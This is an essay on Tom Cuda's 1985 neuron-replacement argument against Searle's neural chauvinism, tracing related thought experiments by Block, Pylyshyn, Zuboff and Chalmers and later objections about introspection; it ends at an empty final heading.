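# Tom Cuda's neuron-replacement argument against neural chauvinism (1985)

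## Searle, functionalism and the first replacement stories (1978–1984)

Tom Cuda's neuron-replacement argument is about a question in the philosophy of mind, whether consciousness depends on what the brain is made of. Cuda presented it in his 1985 *Philosophical Studies* paper "Against Neural Chauvinism". Neural chauvinism is the view that a functional copy of a brain can lack a mind because it is not made of neurons or of something with their special powers. Cuda's opponent was the Berkeley philosopher John Searle, who held that something could match a human brain neuron for neuron in function and still have no conscious states. Cuda replied with the story of a man called Fred, whose neurons are replaced one at a time by tiny people who do the same work.

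Cuda joined a dispute that had been running for some years, and others had already used most of the elements of his argument, including the tiny people.

### Functionalism, qualia and isomorphs

The dispute was mostly about which physical things can have minds, rather than about physicalism, the view that everything, minds included, is physical. Physicalists agree that a headache is a physical process in the head, but that leaves open whether a headache requires neurons or could occur in anything that worked in the same way.

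Functionalists define a mental state by what it does (its causes, its effects and its relations to other states), so they say that any material that can play this role would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* contrasts causal roles with the stuff that plays them, whether neurons or transistors.

Ned Block's 1978 essay *Troubles with Functionalism* illustrates the idea with a machine that sells Coke for a dime. The machine has two states, S1 and S2. In S1, a dime produces a Coke and the machine stays in S1, while a nickel produces nothing and moves it to S2. In S2, a nickel produces a Coke, a dime produces a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to S1. Block calls this description a machine table. It defines S1 and S2 only by these rules, so the machine could be built with levers or relays. On the simplest version of functionalism,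 pain is a state of this sort in a vastly larger table.

Block also gives a toy theory of pain, in which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry wrinkles the brow. Someone could build a box with artificial skin, a tape recorder and a movable brow that met these conditions and felt nothing. It would lack qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels. Functionalists accept this, but they bet that anything that met the conditions of some much richer theory would be in pain.

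Two Coke machines that follow the same table, one built of brass levers and the other of transistors, are functional isomorphs, at least at the coarse grain of that table. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) describes a system's functional organisation by its parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the present states of the others and on outside inputs. Two systems are isomorphs if they share this organisation and are in corresponding states at the time, so a sleeping person is not an isomorph of a twin who is awake. The grain matters because a brain described only as two hemispheres that affect each other has the same organisation as many mindless things. Chalmers therefore asks for a grain fine enough to fix all of a system's behaviour, and thinks that in the brain the level of single neurons probably suffices.

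### Block's billion people

Block thought functionalism was false. He imagines a body that looks human from the outside but has a head full of little men. Signals from the sense organs switch on lamps inside the head, buttons send signals to the muscles, and a card on the wall shows the current state of the machine table. Each man is responsible for one entry in the table. For instance, when the card shows G and lamp 17 lights up, one man presses button 191 and changes the card to M. If the table describes you adequately, the head full of men is functionally equivalent to you.

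Block then scales the example up. The government of China, converted to functionalism, gives each of its billion citizens a two-way radio and one line of the machine table to carry out. Satellites display the current state to everyone, and the country runs an artificial body for an hour. Popular retellings usually have each citizen play one neuron, but Block's arrangement need not resemble a network of brain cells, and he points out that theories of human neurophysiology would not apply to it. The case is therefore a stronger objection to functionalists who care only about the table than to someone who asks for a copy at the level of neurons.

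He answers two obvious objections. The first is that the country would be very slow. He replies that people might one day meet intelligent creatures whose conversation shows up only in time-lapse films, and slowness would be a poor reason to deny them minds. The second is that an hour is too short for the country to share anyone's organization. He replies that organization depends on what a system would do if it received other inputs or were in other states, so a system can have it even for an instant.

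Block thinks it is at least seriously doubtful that the country feels anything. If it doesn't, a system can be in the state that functionalists identify with pain without feeling pain, so the identification is wrong. He calls this the absent qualia argument.

It supports one of two recurring charges in his essay. A theory of mind is too liberal if it implies that mindless things have minds, and functionalism looks too liberal if it implies that the Chinese system has one. A theory is chauvinist if it implies that things with minds lack them. Block's example is the theory that pain is a type of brain state, which implies that a creature without a brain cannot be in pain, even if it is suffering. (He calls this theory "physicalism", a narrower use of the word than the one given above.) He argues that functionalists cannot escape both charges, because any version of their view strict enough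 to exclude the homunculi will also exclude some genuine minds.

Block admits that the argument relies heavily on an intuitive reaction to a strange case. Brains don't seem like things that could have headaches either, but he answers that people know from their own case that brains can have qualia and have no such knowledge about nations. The nation's groans can also be explained without pain, since somebody designed it to groan as a person would. Chalmers regards the exchange of intuitions as a stand-off. He sees no obvious reason why a suitably organized population could not produce experience if a mass of neurons can.

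Another story in Block's essay points to the opposite conclusion. Creatures far smaller than electrons build tiny ships and fly them so as to imitate elementary particles, in such numbers that the ships make up what passes for oxygen and carbon. A human colonist arrives, eats and breathes this matter, and after a few years consists mostly of it. Block thinks the colonist would feel and think exactly as before, because the electrochemistry of the synapses (the junctions between neurons) has not changed. So in 1978 one of functionalism's sharpest critics had already accepted that a brain could keep its mind while its matter was gradually replaced by something little people operate. He could accept this because the replacement takes place below the level at which neurons function, whereas in the stories that followed the neurons themselves are replaced.

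### Searle's water pipes

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle attacks what he calls strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook for matching symbols by their shapes. By following the rules, he produces written answers that pass for a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. He concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. His stated subject is intentionality, the property thoughts have of being about something, though he told his critics he could have made the same argument about pains and tickles.

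The brain simulator reply is the one Searle takes up that leads to Cuda. It concerns a hypothetical program that, instead of using stored facts about the world, simulates the actual sequence of neuron firings in the brain of a native Chinese speaker who is reading a story and answering questions about it. Proponents of the reply argue that if this machine does not understand Chinese, we have no grounds for saying that the speaker does.

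Searle finds this an odd thing for a believer in strong AI to say, since the doctrine's appeal was that one could study the mind without doing neurophysiology. He then replaces the computer with a system of water pipes and valves, operated by the man in the room, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When symbols come in, the man looks up which valves to open and close, and after all the right "firings" the answers come out at the other end. Searle argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He rejects the suggestion that they understand it together, because the man could in principle work through the whole system of pipes in his imagination and still not understand Chinese.

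According to Searle, the simulator copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's causal powers, in particular its power to produce mental states. He holds that the real properties of the sequence of synapses matter, not "the formal shadow cast by the sequence of synapses".

Searle's water pipes test the role of the brain's chemistry less directly than they seem to. The man opens every valve himself, following a book, so no valve ever opens another. A reader who feels sure that nothing there understands Chinese may be reacting to the man, who plainly doesn't, rather than to the loss of the brain's chemistry. A fairer test would leave the brain running in its own skull, let each part act on its neighbours as before, and change only what the parts are made of.

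Searle calls his positive view biological naturalism. He holds that specific biological powers of the brain cause consciousness, and that a copy of the brain's formal organization need not have those powers. On this view, the mind is as much a part of nature as digestion is.

Searle allows that Martians might have minds even with something quite different from neurons in their heads, and he compares the question with whether a chemistry other than that of chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. He says that an artificial nervous system with axons and dendrites sufficiently like ours could obviously think, because duplicating the causes duplicates the effects. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), he still allows that a thinking machine made of silicon chips or vacuum tubes might be possible for all anyone knows. The word "chauvinism" therefore fits him only in a qualified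 sense. He claims that sameness of organization does not guarantee sameness of mind, and that the material must have the right powers, which he does not identify.

### Chips, a demon and a scattered brain

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed Searle's article with many commentaries and his response to them. One commentator, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, described in a few lines what would become the standard form of the replacement story. He imagined integrated circuit chips replacing more and more of the cells in your brain, each chip having exactly the same input-output function as the cell it replaced. If Searle is right, Pylyshyn wrote, you would very likely go on speaking just as you do now, "except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it". What other people heard as words would be, for you, noises that the circuits made you produce.

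Pylyshyn meant this to embarrass Searle. He asked whether the right kind of stuff was supposed to be groups of cells, single neurons, protein molecules or atoms of carbon. He argued that whichever level Searle named, someone could simulate it in the wrong kind of stuff. He also thought Searle's own example undercut him, because the man in the Chinese room has a brain of exactly the right stuff and understands no Chinese. This second objection fails because Searle needs the brain's powers to be necessary for understanding, and nobody supposes that having a brain is enough for knowing Chinese.

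Searle replied that Pylyshyn had misstated his argument, which was only against the idea that a system of chips must have intentionality simply because it runs the right program. He said he had offered no proof that chips couldn't have intentionality, and he considered the question empirical and even testable. Surgeons repairing a damaged brain might find out whether silicon, for example, could duplicate the electrochemical basis of intentionality.

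This correction is fair, but it doesn't dispose of the case. Pylyshyn had stipulated that every chip does what the cell it replaced did. If any such chip, whatever its material, also has the cell's mental powers, then organization at the level of neurons is enough for a mind, at least under the actual laws of nature. If some such chips lack those powers, then a person could go on talking sensibly after their words had lost all meaning, which is the result Pylyshyn found astonishing. It is also hard to see what the surgeons would learn, since the patient would give the same reports either way.

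The philosopher John Haugeland contributed a different story to the same set of commentaries. As Searle restates it, a thin coating on a Chinese-speaking woman's neurons stops them from firing, and a creature Haugeland calls "Searle's demon" steps in and stimulates the neurons as if they had fired. The woman still understands Chinese, but the causal powers that Searle requires now belong to the demon, who understands only English, and no longer to her neurons.

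Searle objected only to the last part of this. He said her neurons still have the right powers and merely need some help, just as a man still has the capacity for consciousness if someone has to wake him by massaging his head. He added that, more generally, a demon who works at a low enough level to reproduce the causes, and not just describe them, will reproduce the mental effects too. This concedes quite a lot, since it allows a person's mind to survive even when an intelligent agent with thoughts of his own is part of the brain's causal chain. But Haugeland had left the neurons in place, so Searle could still credit them with the essential causal role.

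Steven Savitt's "Searle's Demon and the Brain Simulator" took up the demon again. Chalmers lists the paper among the earlier neuron-replacement stories but mistakenly dates it to 1980. According to the publisher's record, Cambridge University Press' *Crossref Citations*, it appeared in 1982 in a later issue of the same journal, alongside a new reply by Searle, "The Chinese Room Revisited".

Arnold Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981), a piece of philosophical fiction, reverses the replacement story by keeping the neurons and removing nearly everything that joins them. A young man's brain lies in a nutrient bath, where his friends feed it pleasant experiences, until a drunken watchman splits it in two. The friends decide that the halves need not touch, and then that neither half need act on the other, so long as a programmed device supplies each with the impulses it would have received.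 Ten centuries later, every neuron has its own bath and attendant. At each early step, a character named Cassander asks whether closeness, or real causal connection, might have been essential to the experience, but he is ignored. The scattered neurons still fire in the old pattern, but none makes another fire. Replacement stories keep this causal connection, so Pylyshyn's chips act on one another just as the cells did.

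Pylyshyn had written that the speaker would "eventually" stop meaning anything, but neither he nor Searle, in his reply, discussed the intermediate stage, when half the cells have been replaced and the patient is still talking to the surgeon. That stage raises the question of whether replacing a brain's parts while preserving its organization would eliminate the mind, and if so, when.

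## Cuda's argument: homunculi take over Fred's brain (1985)

Cuda addressed physicalists who reject functionalism because it would grant minds to things like Searle's water-pipe brain, and argued that this is a bad reason to reject it. He did not claim to prove functionalism, and he left dualist objections aside.

The second restriction makes Cuda's task easier. A dualist who believes in souls could say that Fred's soul departs at the four-billionth operation and that no physical fact explains why. Searle can't say this, because he thinks physical facts about the brain cause consciousness. On his view, a change in Fred's consciousness needs a physical change that could account for it.

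According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on functionalism, the view is compatible with dualism, provided that non-physical mental states and physical states cause each other.

### The operations on Fred

Cuda's homunculi are tiny people who know neurophysiology and have a device for reading and changing the state of a neuron. The first operation on Fred removes a single cell, which Cuda calls the A neuron. A homunculus takes over its work just before it is removed. He has a list of the neurons that were connected to it. He reads the ones that used to affect the A neuron, works out what it would have done, and uses the device to produce the same effects on the neurons it used to influence.

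Later operations replace more neurons with homunculi in the same way, until homunculi do the work of all the neurons. Once two connected neurons have both been replaced, the first homunculus has no neuron left to alter, so he has to tell the second homunculus directly that he has "fired". One way to fill in the story is to have him ring a bell.

A simplified model of a neuron shows why the rest of the brain carries on as before. Suppose the A neuron has three inputs with weights of 2, 1 and −1, so the third input inhibits it. The neuron fires if the weights of its active inputs add up to at least 2.

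| Active inputs | Total | Does it fire? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No |
| One | 2 | Yes |
| Two | 1 | No |
| Three | −1 | No |
| One and two | 3 | Yes |
| One and three | 1 | No |
| Two and three | 0 | No |
| One, two and three | 2 | Yes |

A homunculus who follows this table sends the same signals the A neuron would have sent in all eight situations. The neurons that receive those signals therefore do what they would have done anyway, and so do the neurons they affect in turn. If all the remaining neurons are in the right state at one moment, they will be at the next, for as long as the homunculus keeps up. Fred still says that his head hurts whenever he would have said so before the operation.

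Real neurons are much more complicated. The homunculus would have to match the timing of the signals and allow for learning. If repeated use raised the weight of input two from 1 to 2, for example, that input alone would now make the neuron fire, and he would have to correct his table. The principle still holds as long as some rule, however long, describes what the neuron does to its neighbours.

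The homunculus also has to respond to whatever inputs its neuron receives. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) discuss a different thought experiment, in which researchers record the electrical pulses of every neuron in a participant's brain during a conscious experience and later play them back into the same neurons. A recording fixes in advance when each neuron fires. Suppose the A neuron fired during the recording because only input one was active. If input three also became active during playback, the recording would still make the neuron fire, whereas Cuda's homunculus would see a total of 1 and do nothing. Fred can therefore answer a question he has never been asked, and his brain keeps its organization as well as its past pattern of activity.

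### The argument in steps

The following is a reconstruction of the reasoning, not Cuda's own wording.

1. Before the first operation, Fred has conscious states.
2. Each operation leaves his functioning unchanged.
3. Enough operations produce a final Fred in whom homunculi do the work of every neuron.
4. If the final Fred has no conscious states, he lost them either at one operation or bit by bit.
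5. He did not lose them at one operation.
6. He did not lose them bit by bit.
7. So the final Fred has conscious states.

Searle accepts that Fred starts out conscious. He can hardly object to the premise that Fred's brain keeps functioning the same way, since his own claim was about a system that matches a brain neuron for neuron. That leaves the two ways in which Fred might lose consciousness.

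Suppose Fred's consciousness disappears in a single operation. He is complaining about his headache, and halfway through the sentence a homunculus takes over one more cell. Fred then stops feeling pain, or anything else, but finishes the sentence exactly as he would have anyway. It's hard to see how one cell could make this difference. If the surgeons had replaced that cell first, Fred would presumably have stayed conscious, so the cell can't be special in itself. Searle would have to say that consciousness requires a certain number or arrangement of real neurons and that having one fewer eliminates it completely. Biological naturalism gives no reason to expect such a cut-off.

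Suppose instead that Fred's experience disappears bit by bit. Partway through the replacement, he has lost a good part of it. If the surgeons started with the areas that handle vision, he might see almost nothing while describing a sunset in detail. If they worked evenly across the brain, everything might be faint. Either way, he plans his day, answers questions about his headache and remembers yesterday just as he would with all his neurons. He shows none of the usual signs of a fading mind, such as confusion or drowsiness. Chalmers later built his own case for silicon brains around this middle stage.

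The argument poses a further difficulty for Searle in particular, because he thinks consciousness affects behavior, as when people drink because they feel thirsty. Even if Fred's thirst can fade while he reaches for the glass exactly as before, it doesn't follow that the feeling never caused the reaching. Searle can say that the feeling used to move Fred's arm and that homunculi now move it by another route. But he can't point to any effect on the rest of Fred that reveals the change.

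So Searle has to deny step 5 or step 6, and denying step 6 fits his view better. If neurons cause consciousness by some biological power, as cells in a battery produce a voltage, it's natural to expect fewer neurons to cause less of it. Searle (1998) later wrote in *Brain Research Reviews* that neurons and synapses might turn out to be the wrong anatomical units for explaining consciousness, although some elements of brain anatomy must be the right ones. He would still have to deny one of the two steps. If the right units are clusters of thousands of neurons, Fred loses his experience cluster by cluster, and if they are structures inside the neuron, he loses it neuron by neuron. Either way, there is a stage at which Fred is only partly conscious but functions perfectly, unless replacing a single unit ends his experience all at once.

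The argument does not prove that such a person is impossible. Its force depends on how strange one finds him, and a philosopher who is already sure that homunculi cannot produce a mind may find him less strange than a fully replaced Fred who is conscious. But Searle had answered Pylyshyn without discussing the half-replaced patient. To answer Cuda, Searle has to say something about that patient, who is awake and talking.

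### Why the argument needs unchanged functioning

A simpler argument resembles Cuda's but is much worse. Its premise is that replacing one neuron never makes the difference between having a conscious mind and lacking one, and its conclusion is that replacing all the neurons can't make the difference either.

The problem is that the same reasoning applies if the surgeons remove neurons without replacing them. Losing one neuron wouldn't end Fred's consciousness, and neither would losing the next, so by this logic he would still be conscious after losing them all. This is the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing a single grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap.

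Cuda's argument depends on Fred's functioning staying the same as homunculi replace his neurons. If the neurons simply disappeared, we would expect him to lose experience gradually. He would slur his words, forget names, fall asleep and eventually die, and his experience and abilities would decline together. When homunculi take over, his abilities don't decline, so a gradual loss would mean that his experience faded while the rest of his mind kept working as before.

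Popular versions of the argument often leave out what the patient experiences partway through the replacement. In *Can computers become conscious?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a familiar case for conscious machines in which functionally equivalent silicon chips replace a person's neurons one by one, and the question is whether there is "some magical moment" at which consciousness would be extinguished. A defender of Searle can answer that there is no such moment because consciousness fades gradually, as day turns into night. The defender still has to explain what the patient's experience is like while it fades.

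### Homunculi instead of chips

Most later authors prefer chips, which are easier to take seriously. But with homunculi, Fred ends up as the kind of system that critics of functionalism call absurd. The book chapter *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, for instance, uses a robot controlled by the population of China, and concludes that if the common intuition that it has no mind is right, "functionalism of just about any variety must be false". Someone who looks only at the final Fred will probably have the same intuition. Cuda gives a reason to distrust it by starting with an ordinary conscious man and reaching the final Fred through steps that each seem harmless.

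If Fred's neurons were replaced with silicon chips instead of homunculi, Searle could accept that Fred was conscious and attribute his consciousness to the silicon, since he had already allowed that silicon might turn out to have the right causal powers. It would be much odder to say that a crowd of people with tables and bells happens to share the special biochemistry of neurons. Cuda's story also goes further than Haugeland's demon, because by the end Fred has no neurons left that Searle could say make him conscious.

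Searle could still reply that the homunculi reproduce the brain's causes at a low enough level, as he said a demon might. But if taking over each neuron's effects on its neighbours counts as reproducing those causes, then a copy at the level of neurons is enough for a mind, which he had denied.

Even if Cuda's argument succeeds, it does not show that every system critics have ridiculed has a mind. The homunculi copy Fred neuron by neuron, whereas Block's citizens follow a machine table that need not resemble a brain. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* calls the level of neurons ridiculously fine-grained for its own example. A reader could therefore accept that Fred stays conscious and still deny that Block's China feels anything. The reader could also deny that functionalism correctly defines mental states. Perhaps the organization of Fred's brain causes his headache as a matter of natural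 law, but the headache is more than a state with that role.

An obvious objection is that none of this could happen, because no person could fit into the space of a neuron or work as fast as one. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* admits similar problems with its population of China, which is too small, too slow and likely to get bored, but replies that we can still fairly ask about a case if it is intelligible. This reply is good enough against Searle, because he relied on an equally impractical set of pipes. It is less satisfactory if the question is what could happen under the actual laws of nature (nomological possibility). If those laws allow only a neuron to do a neuron's job, Fred's case never arises, and an argument from it helps little in deciding what real machines could feel.

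### The homunculi's own minds

The homunculi that replace Fred's neurons have thoughts and feelings, while neurons (as far as anyone knows) don't. But the homunculi only take over jobs that cells without any intelligence were already doing. Cuda doesn't use them to explain how Fred came to have a mind, since Fred had one before they arrived. His argument therefore avoids an objection that philosophers sometimes raise against a theory, that it explains the mind by putting a smaller mind inside it. For example, a theory that explains vision by an inner viewer leaves the inner viewer's vision unexplained. In *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, Figdor describes the usual remedy, which is to posit stupider and stupider homunculi until the last ones need no intelligence, although she argues that the supposed fallacy isn't one.

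A more serious worry is that Fred's mind might disappear, leaving only the minds of the homunculi. Hilary Putnam, one of the founders of functionalism, had proposed excluding systems whose parts have minds of their own, and Block told his story of the tiny ships to counter that proposal. Fred is a harder case than Block's colonist because his homunculi replace whole neurons, but the rule looks just as arbitrary when applied to him. It would be surprising if Fred got his headache back because the homunculi fell into a trance while continuing to do their work.

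It also matters how much each homunculus knows. *A Two Seater Homunculus* (2013), a post on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, describes a brother and sister who take over a man called Bill. They use a sort of screen to watch what his eyes take in and miniature speakers to hear what he hears. They control his limbs and mouth together, settling disagreements by quick negotiation. The post suggests that Bill may no longer exist, although he didn't notice his gradual disappearance. When Bill says something clever, it is because the siblings are clever.

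Nothing like this happens in Fred. The homunculus who replaced the A neuron sees three inputs and a total. He doesn't know whether Fred is doing arithmetic or smelling coffee, and a much less intelligent homunculus with the same table could do the job equally well. So the body's behavior needs a different explanation in each story, even if an observer couldn't tell Fred from Bill from the outside.

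Unlike a neuron, a homunculus might get tired of following his table or decide to give Fred a headache. If he might act on such thoughts, Fred's organization has changed, because a system's organization includes what it would do in other circumstances. The story therefore needs homunculi who would never act on them. Their thoughts then have no effect on Fred, which makes it harder to see why those thoughts should determine whether he is conscious.

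## Silicon versions by Searle and Chalmers, and the dispute over introspection (1992–2024)

Searle eventually described a patient partway through the replacement in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He imagined that you are slowly going blind because your brain is deteriorating. As a last resort, doctors put silicon chips into your visual cortex, and your sight comes back. The deterioration continues and the doctors keep adding chips, until you have no neurons left and can hear the chips rattle when you shake your head. Searle called the story "an old chestnut" and said he didn't know who had used it first.

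### Searle's three outcomes

In the first outcome, your mental life goes on as before because the chips cause both your behavior and the experiences that normally produce it. Searle accepts that this is logically possible but thinks it "empirically absurd" to suppose that silicon could duplicate all the causal powers of neurons. He had been less sure in 1980, when he told Pylyshyn that surgeons might one day find out whether silicon could do this.

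In the second outcome, your consciousness shrinks while your behavior stays the same. When the doctors hold up a red object and ask what you see, you want to cry out that you are going blind, but you hear your own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." In the end you have no experience at all, and nobody else can tell. Searle suggests this could happen if consciousness depends on particular regions, such as the reticular formation in the brainstem, and these fail while the chips keep turning the nervous system's inputs into the usual outputs.

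In the third outcome, your mind stays intact but your behavior disappears. You lie completely paralysed and hear the doctors agree that you are brain-dead and that they might as well unplug you. Searle points out that Guillain-Barré syndrome can leave real patients in something like this condition.

He concludes from the last two outcomes that behavior is neither sufficient nor necessary for a mind. He distinguishes the brain's capacity to cause consciousness from its capacity to move the body, so he sees no conceptual link between having experiences and acting in any particular way.

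A defender of Cuda can accept all of this, because Cuda's argument depends on what happens inside the head as well as on what the body does. Searle's second outcome is a problem for Cuda's argument only if the patient's internal organization also stays the same, but Searle stipulates only that the chips reproduce the nervous system's overall inputs and outputs. If the patient's amazement and horror make any part of the brain work differently, the organization has changed and the patient is not in Fred's position.

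### Chalmers, Robot and Joe

Chalmers gave the best-known version of the replacement story in his 1995 paper, and again in a book the following year. He defends the principle of organizational invariance, that functional isomorphs of a conscious system have the same experiences as it does. He starts by assuming the opposite, that a functional isomorph of him called Robot, with silicon chips in place of neurons, feels nothing. There could then be a series of beings between Chalmers and Robot, each with slightly more silicon than the one before.

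The first chip needs tiny transducers to convert electrical signals and ions into digital signals and back. Once two neighbouring neurons have been replaced, a digital connection can link their chips directly. By the end of the series, chemistry is no longer essential. If glial cells, which support the neurons, turn out to matter, chips take over their work too. Chalmers places every member of the series at the same basketball game, with shouting fans, bright red and yellow uniforms and a throbbing headache.

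If Robot feels nothing, experience must either vanish at one step or fade. Chalmers calls the first possibility suddenly disappearing qualia. Switching back and forth between one neuron and its chip would then turn a whole field of experience on and off. The surgeons could also replace that neuron in stages, in which case a few molecules would determine whether there was any experience. He argues that any cut-off would be arbitrary and that the laws of nature would contain a jump unlike any found elsewhere. Even when small causes have large effects, he says, the effect varies continuously with the cause, so there would be intermediate degrees of experience.

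The remaining possibility is fading qualia. Joe is a being about halfway along the series, whose experience has faded a good deal but not completely. Where Chalmers sees bright red, Joe sees a faint pink, and several shades that Chalmers can tell apart look the same to him. Joe hears the crowd as a distant rumble and feels the headache as a slight twinge. But he is a functional isomorph of Chalmers, so he talks about the vivid uniforms, complains about the noise and sorts the shades correctly. He also sincerely judges that his experience is vivid, at least if what someone judges depends on how their brain functions. He is then wrong about almost everything he feels, and can't correct the error by paying closer attention.

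Cuda's argument relied on how strange the half-replaced Fred would be. Chalmers identifies what is strange about such a person and makes it a premise about introspection. He holds that a conscious being who is rational and attentive, and whose mind is working properly, can form reasonably accurate judgments about its own experience. He bases this on familiar cases. As people fall asleep, their experiences fade, but they don't go on believing that they are wide awake. Dogs probably have a poorer experience of color than people do, and are also worse at telling colors apart. But Joe's experience fades while everything else about him works as well as ever.

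Searle's second patient seems to escape this difficulty, since he knows he is going blind but can't say so. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could support this knowledge. Unless beliefs are independent of the physical world, a new belief must change how the brain functions. Joe's surviving neurons are doing exactly what they would do in an ordinary brain, where they help support thoughts about basketball. The chips can't be supporting the new belief either, because Searle presumably wouldn't accept that chips have thoughts. So nothing in Joe's head could be the thought "I can't see anything" or the wish to cry out.

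This is a good reply to Searle's second outcome, provided the patient's organization is unchanged. Searle can still claim that the patient's experience fades, but he then has to accept that the patient is contented and mistaken, not horrified. Chalmers notes that his principle doesn't apply to the paralysed patient, because chips that leave someone unable to move have failed to copy the organization.

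### Back to the homunculi, and a more limited conclusion

Chalmers extends the argument from chips to homunculi, which gives him the same system that Cuda's operations produce. The homunculi can be people of normal size who work outside the body and communicate with it by radio. He then has fewer and fewer people do the work, using written notes to record the state of each neuron, until one person does everything. This setup is close to Searle's Chinese room. Chalmers thinks the system would still have experiences, although the person inside it would not share them.

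The last extension is harder to accept than the others because it depends on the notes preserving the brain's causal organization while one worker carries out every interaction in turn. Someone could reasonably accept the argument for a crowd of homunculi but doubt that it holds for a single worker.

In another respect, Chalmers claims less than a functionalist would want. He admits that Joe involves no contradiction and argues only that such a person is very unlikely to be possible under the actual laws of nature. As with Fred, the organization might produce a headache by a law of nature without being all there is to the headache. Chalmers calls this position nonreductive functionalism and says it fits some kinds of both dualism and physicalism. Cuda had set dualists aside, but a dualist who believes in such laws can accept Chalmers's whole argument.

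### A switch in the head

Even if fading qualia are impossible, a silicon isomorph might still see blue where you see red. The beings between you and this isomorph might see intermediate colors, all equally vivid and distinct, so unlike Joe, they wouldn't be badly wrong about their experience. Chalmers therefore adds a second argument, which he calls dancing qualia.

Somewhere in the series there must be two beings who differ in no more than a tenth of their brains but have noticeably different experiences, since ten unnoticeable steps couldn't lead from red to blue. Surgeons build the silicon circuit that makes the difference and install it in your head as a backup, with a switch that connects either the circuit or your own neurons to the rest of your brain. When you look at an apple and flip the switch, the apple turns from red to blue, and it turns back to red when you flip the switch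 again. But your organization stays the same, so you don't notice the change, even though you are looking straight at the apple. Chalmers thought this even harder to believe than Joe's case, and in 1995 he considered it the stronger argument.

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance!*, argue that Chalmers confuses a change of experience with an experience of change. They call the person CarboBob when the neurons are connected and SiliBob when the silicon is. CarboBob sees red and SiliBob sees blue, so there is a change of experience. To experience the change, SiliBob would have to compare the blue apple with a memory of a red one. Remembering a color probably uses some of the same visual machinery as seeing it, and that machinery is now silicon. SiliBob therefore remembers the apple as blue and notices no change.

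Chalmers limited the replacement to a small part of the brain to try to forestall the idea that the switch creates a new person. Van Heuveln and colleagues don't insist that there are two people, but they say he has given no reason to assume that one person has both experiences. If there is only one, their account of memory implies that this person misremembers the color of something he was staring at a second ago. That is odd, but less odd than failing to notice an obvious change. Chalmers later reversed his ranking of the two arguments. According to Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), Chalmers regarded fading qualia as the stronger one by 2010.

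### How far can Joe be wrong?

Some people are badly wrong about their own experience, such as patients with blindness denial, who have lost their sight but insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that these patients are no longer fully rational and that the part of the mind that forms beliefs has gone wrong. But Joe reasons well and talks sensibly, without the confused explanations such patients tend to offer.

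Block, who had once imagined the population of China running a body, thinks this begs the question. In *The Border between Seeing and Thinking*, Block (2023) agrees that a sudden loss of consciousness is implausible, because brain processes depend on large groups of neurons. But he disputes Chalmers's description of Joe as free of any "functional pathology". Introspection is supposed to tell people what they are experiencing, and Joe's gets nearly everything wrong. Joe counts as healthy only by a standard based on the causal relations among the parts of his brain, ignoring what he feels. Block argues that insisting on this standard already assumes that function determines experience.

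Chalmers could avoid the word "pathology" by listing the conditions that make people misjudge their experience, such as distraction and self-deception. But as Block says, he would then need a reason to leave Joe's condition off the list.

Block also describes people who are paralysed on one side and deny it. When told to raise the paralysed arm, they say they are doing so, although they can see that it isn't moving. These patients are not quite like Joe, because their mistake shows in what they do, as when they try to walk and fall over. But Block thinks that the mechanisms of perception are distinct from those of reasoning and deciding, so there could be someone whose reasoning worked perfectly and who had only lost touch with their experience.

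His best example uses a theory he doesn't believe, Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose's view that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, which are tiny tubes inside cells. If they were right, microtubules would have been at work in every accurate report anyone has ever made about their experience. Joe has fewer microtubules than other people, so we could expect his reports to go wrong. The familiar cases Chalmers uses to support his premise all involve brains made of neurons, so they fit the microtubule theory, or Searle's biological naturalism, just as well as they fit organizational invariance.

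This seriously weakens Chalmers's argument but may not defeat it. Mogensen, who has his own objection, finds Block's complaint understandable but suspects that someone will answer it, since there is obviously something bizarre about Joe.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel had already argued in 2010 that large introspective mistakes are not bizarre. Some people report that their experience at any moment is full of detail, including the feeling of their feet in their shoes, while others report experiencing only the few things they are attending to. If their experiences are much alike, many of these people are radically wrong about them. Schwitzgebel also mentioned change blindness, in which people miss large changes in what they see. After a brief interruption in a conversation, some don't notice that they are talking to a different person.

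Change blindness is a weak parallel, because people easily see the change once someone tells them where to look, whereas nothing could make Joe see his mistake. The dispute over whether experience is rich or sparse is closer to his case, because thoughtful people who are paying attention have long disagreed and nobody knows how to settle it.

Schwitzgebel's later objection, in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), doesn't depend on ordinary people being poor at introspection. Chalmers's intended reader is unsure whether Robot is conscious. Robot insists that he is, exactly as Chalmers would insist of himself, so this reader must think that such reports can be worthless when they come from a silicon brain. Yet Chalmers asks the same reader to trust the reports of Joe, whose brain is half silicon. The reader could extend trust from Chalmers along the series towards Robot,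 or distrust from Robot back towards Chalmers, and Schwitzgebel sees nothing in the story that favors either.

He adds a deliberately crude model of how Joe's mistake would arise. Suppose one part of the brain handles introspection by checking what is going on in the other parts. This part is still made of neurons, but chips have replaced the visual areas. When it checks for an experience of red, the chips send the signal that neurons would have sent, because the surgeons chose them for that ability. Joe will therefore report red whether or not he experiences it, so his error needs no special explanation.

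Chalmers has a reason to treat Joe and Robot differently, since Joe has some experience to be wrong about, while if Robot is unconscious there is "nobody in there to be wrong". But this helps only if Joe's experience can affect his judgments, and the organization he shares with Robot already determines those. Schwitzgebel does not conclude that silicon brains would lack consciousness. He thinks it unlikely that, of all the intelligent species that probably exist in the universe, humans are among the few made of the right material for it.

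### Homunculi with a schedule

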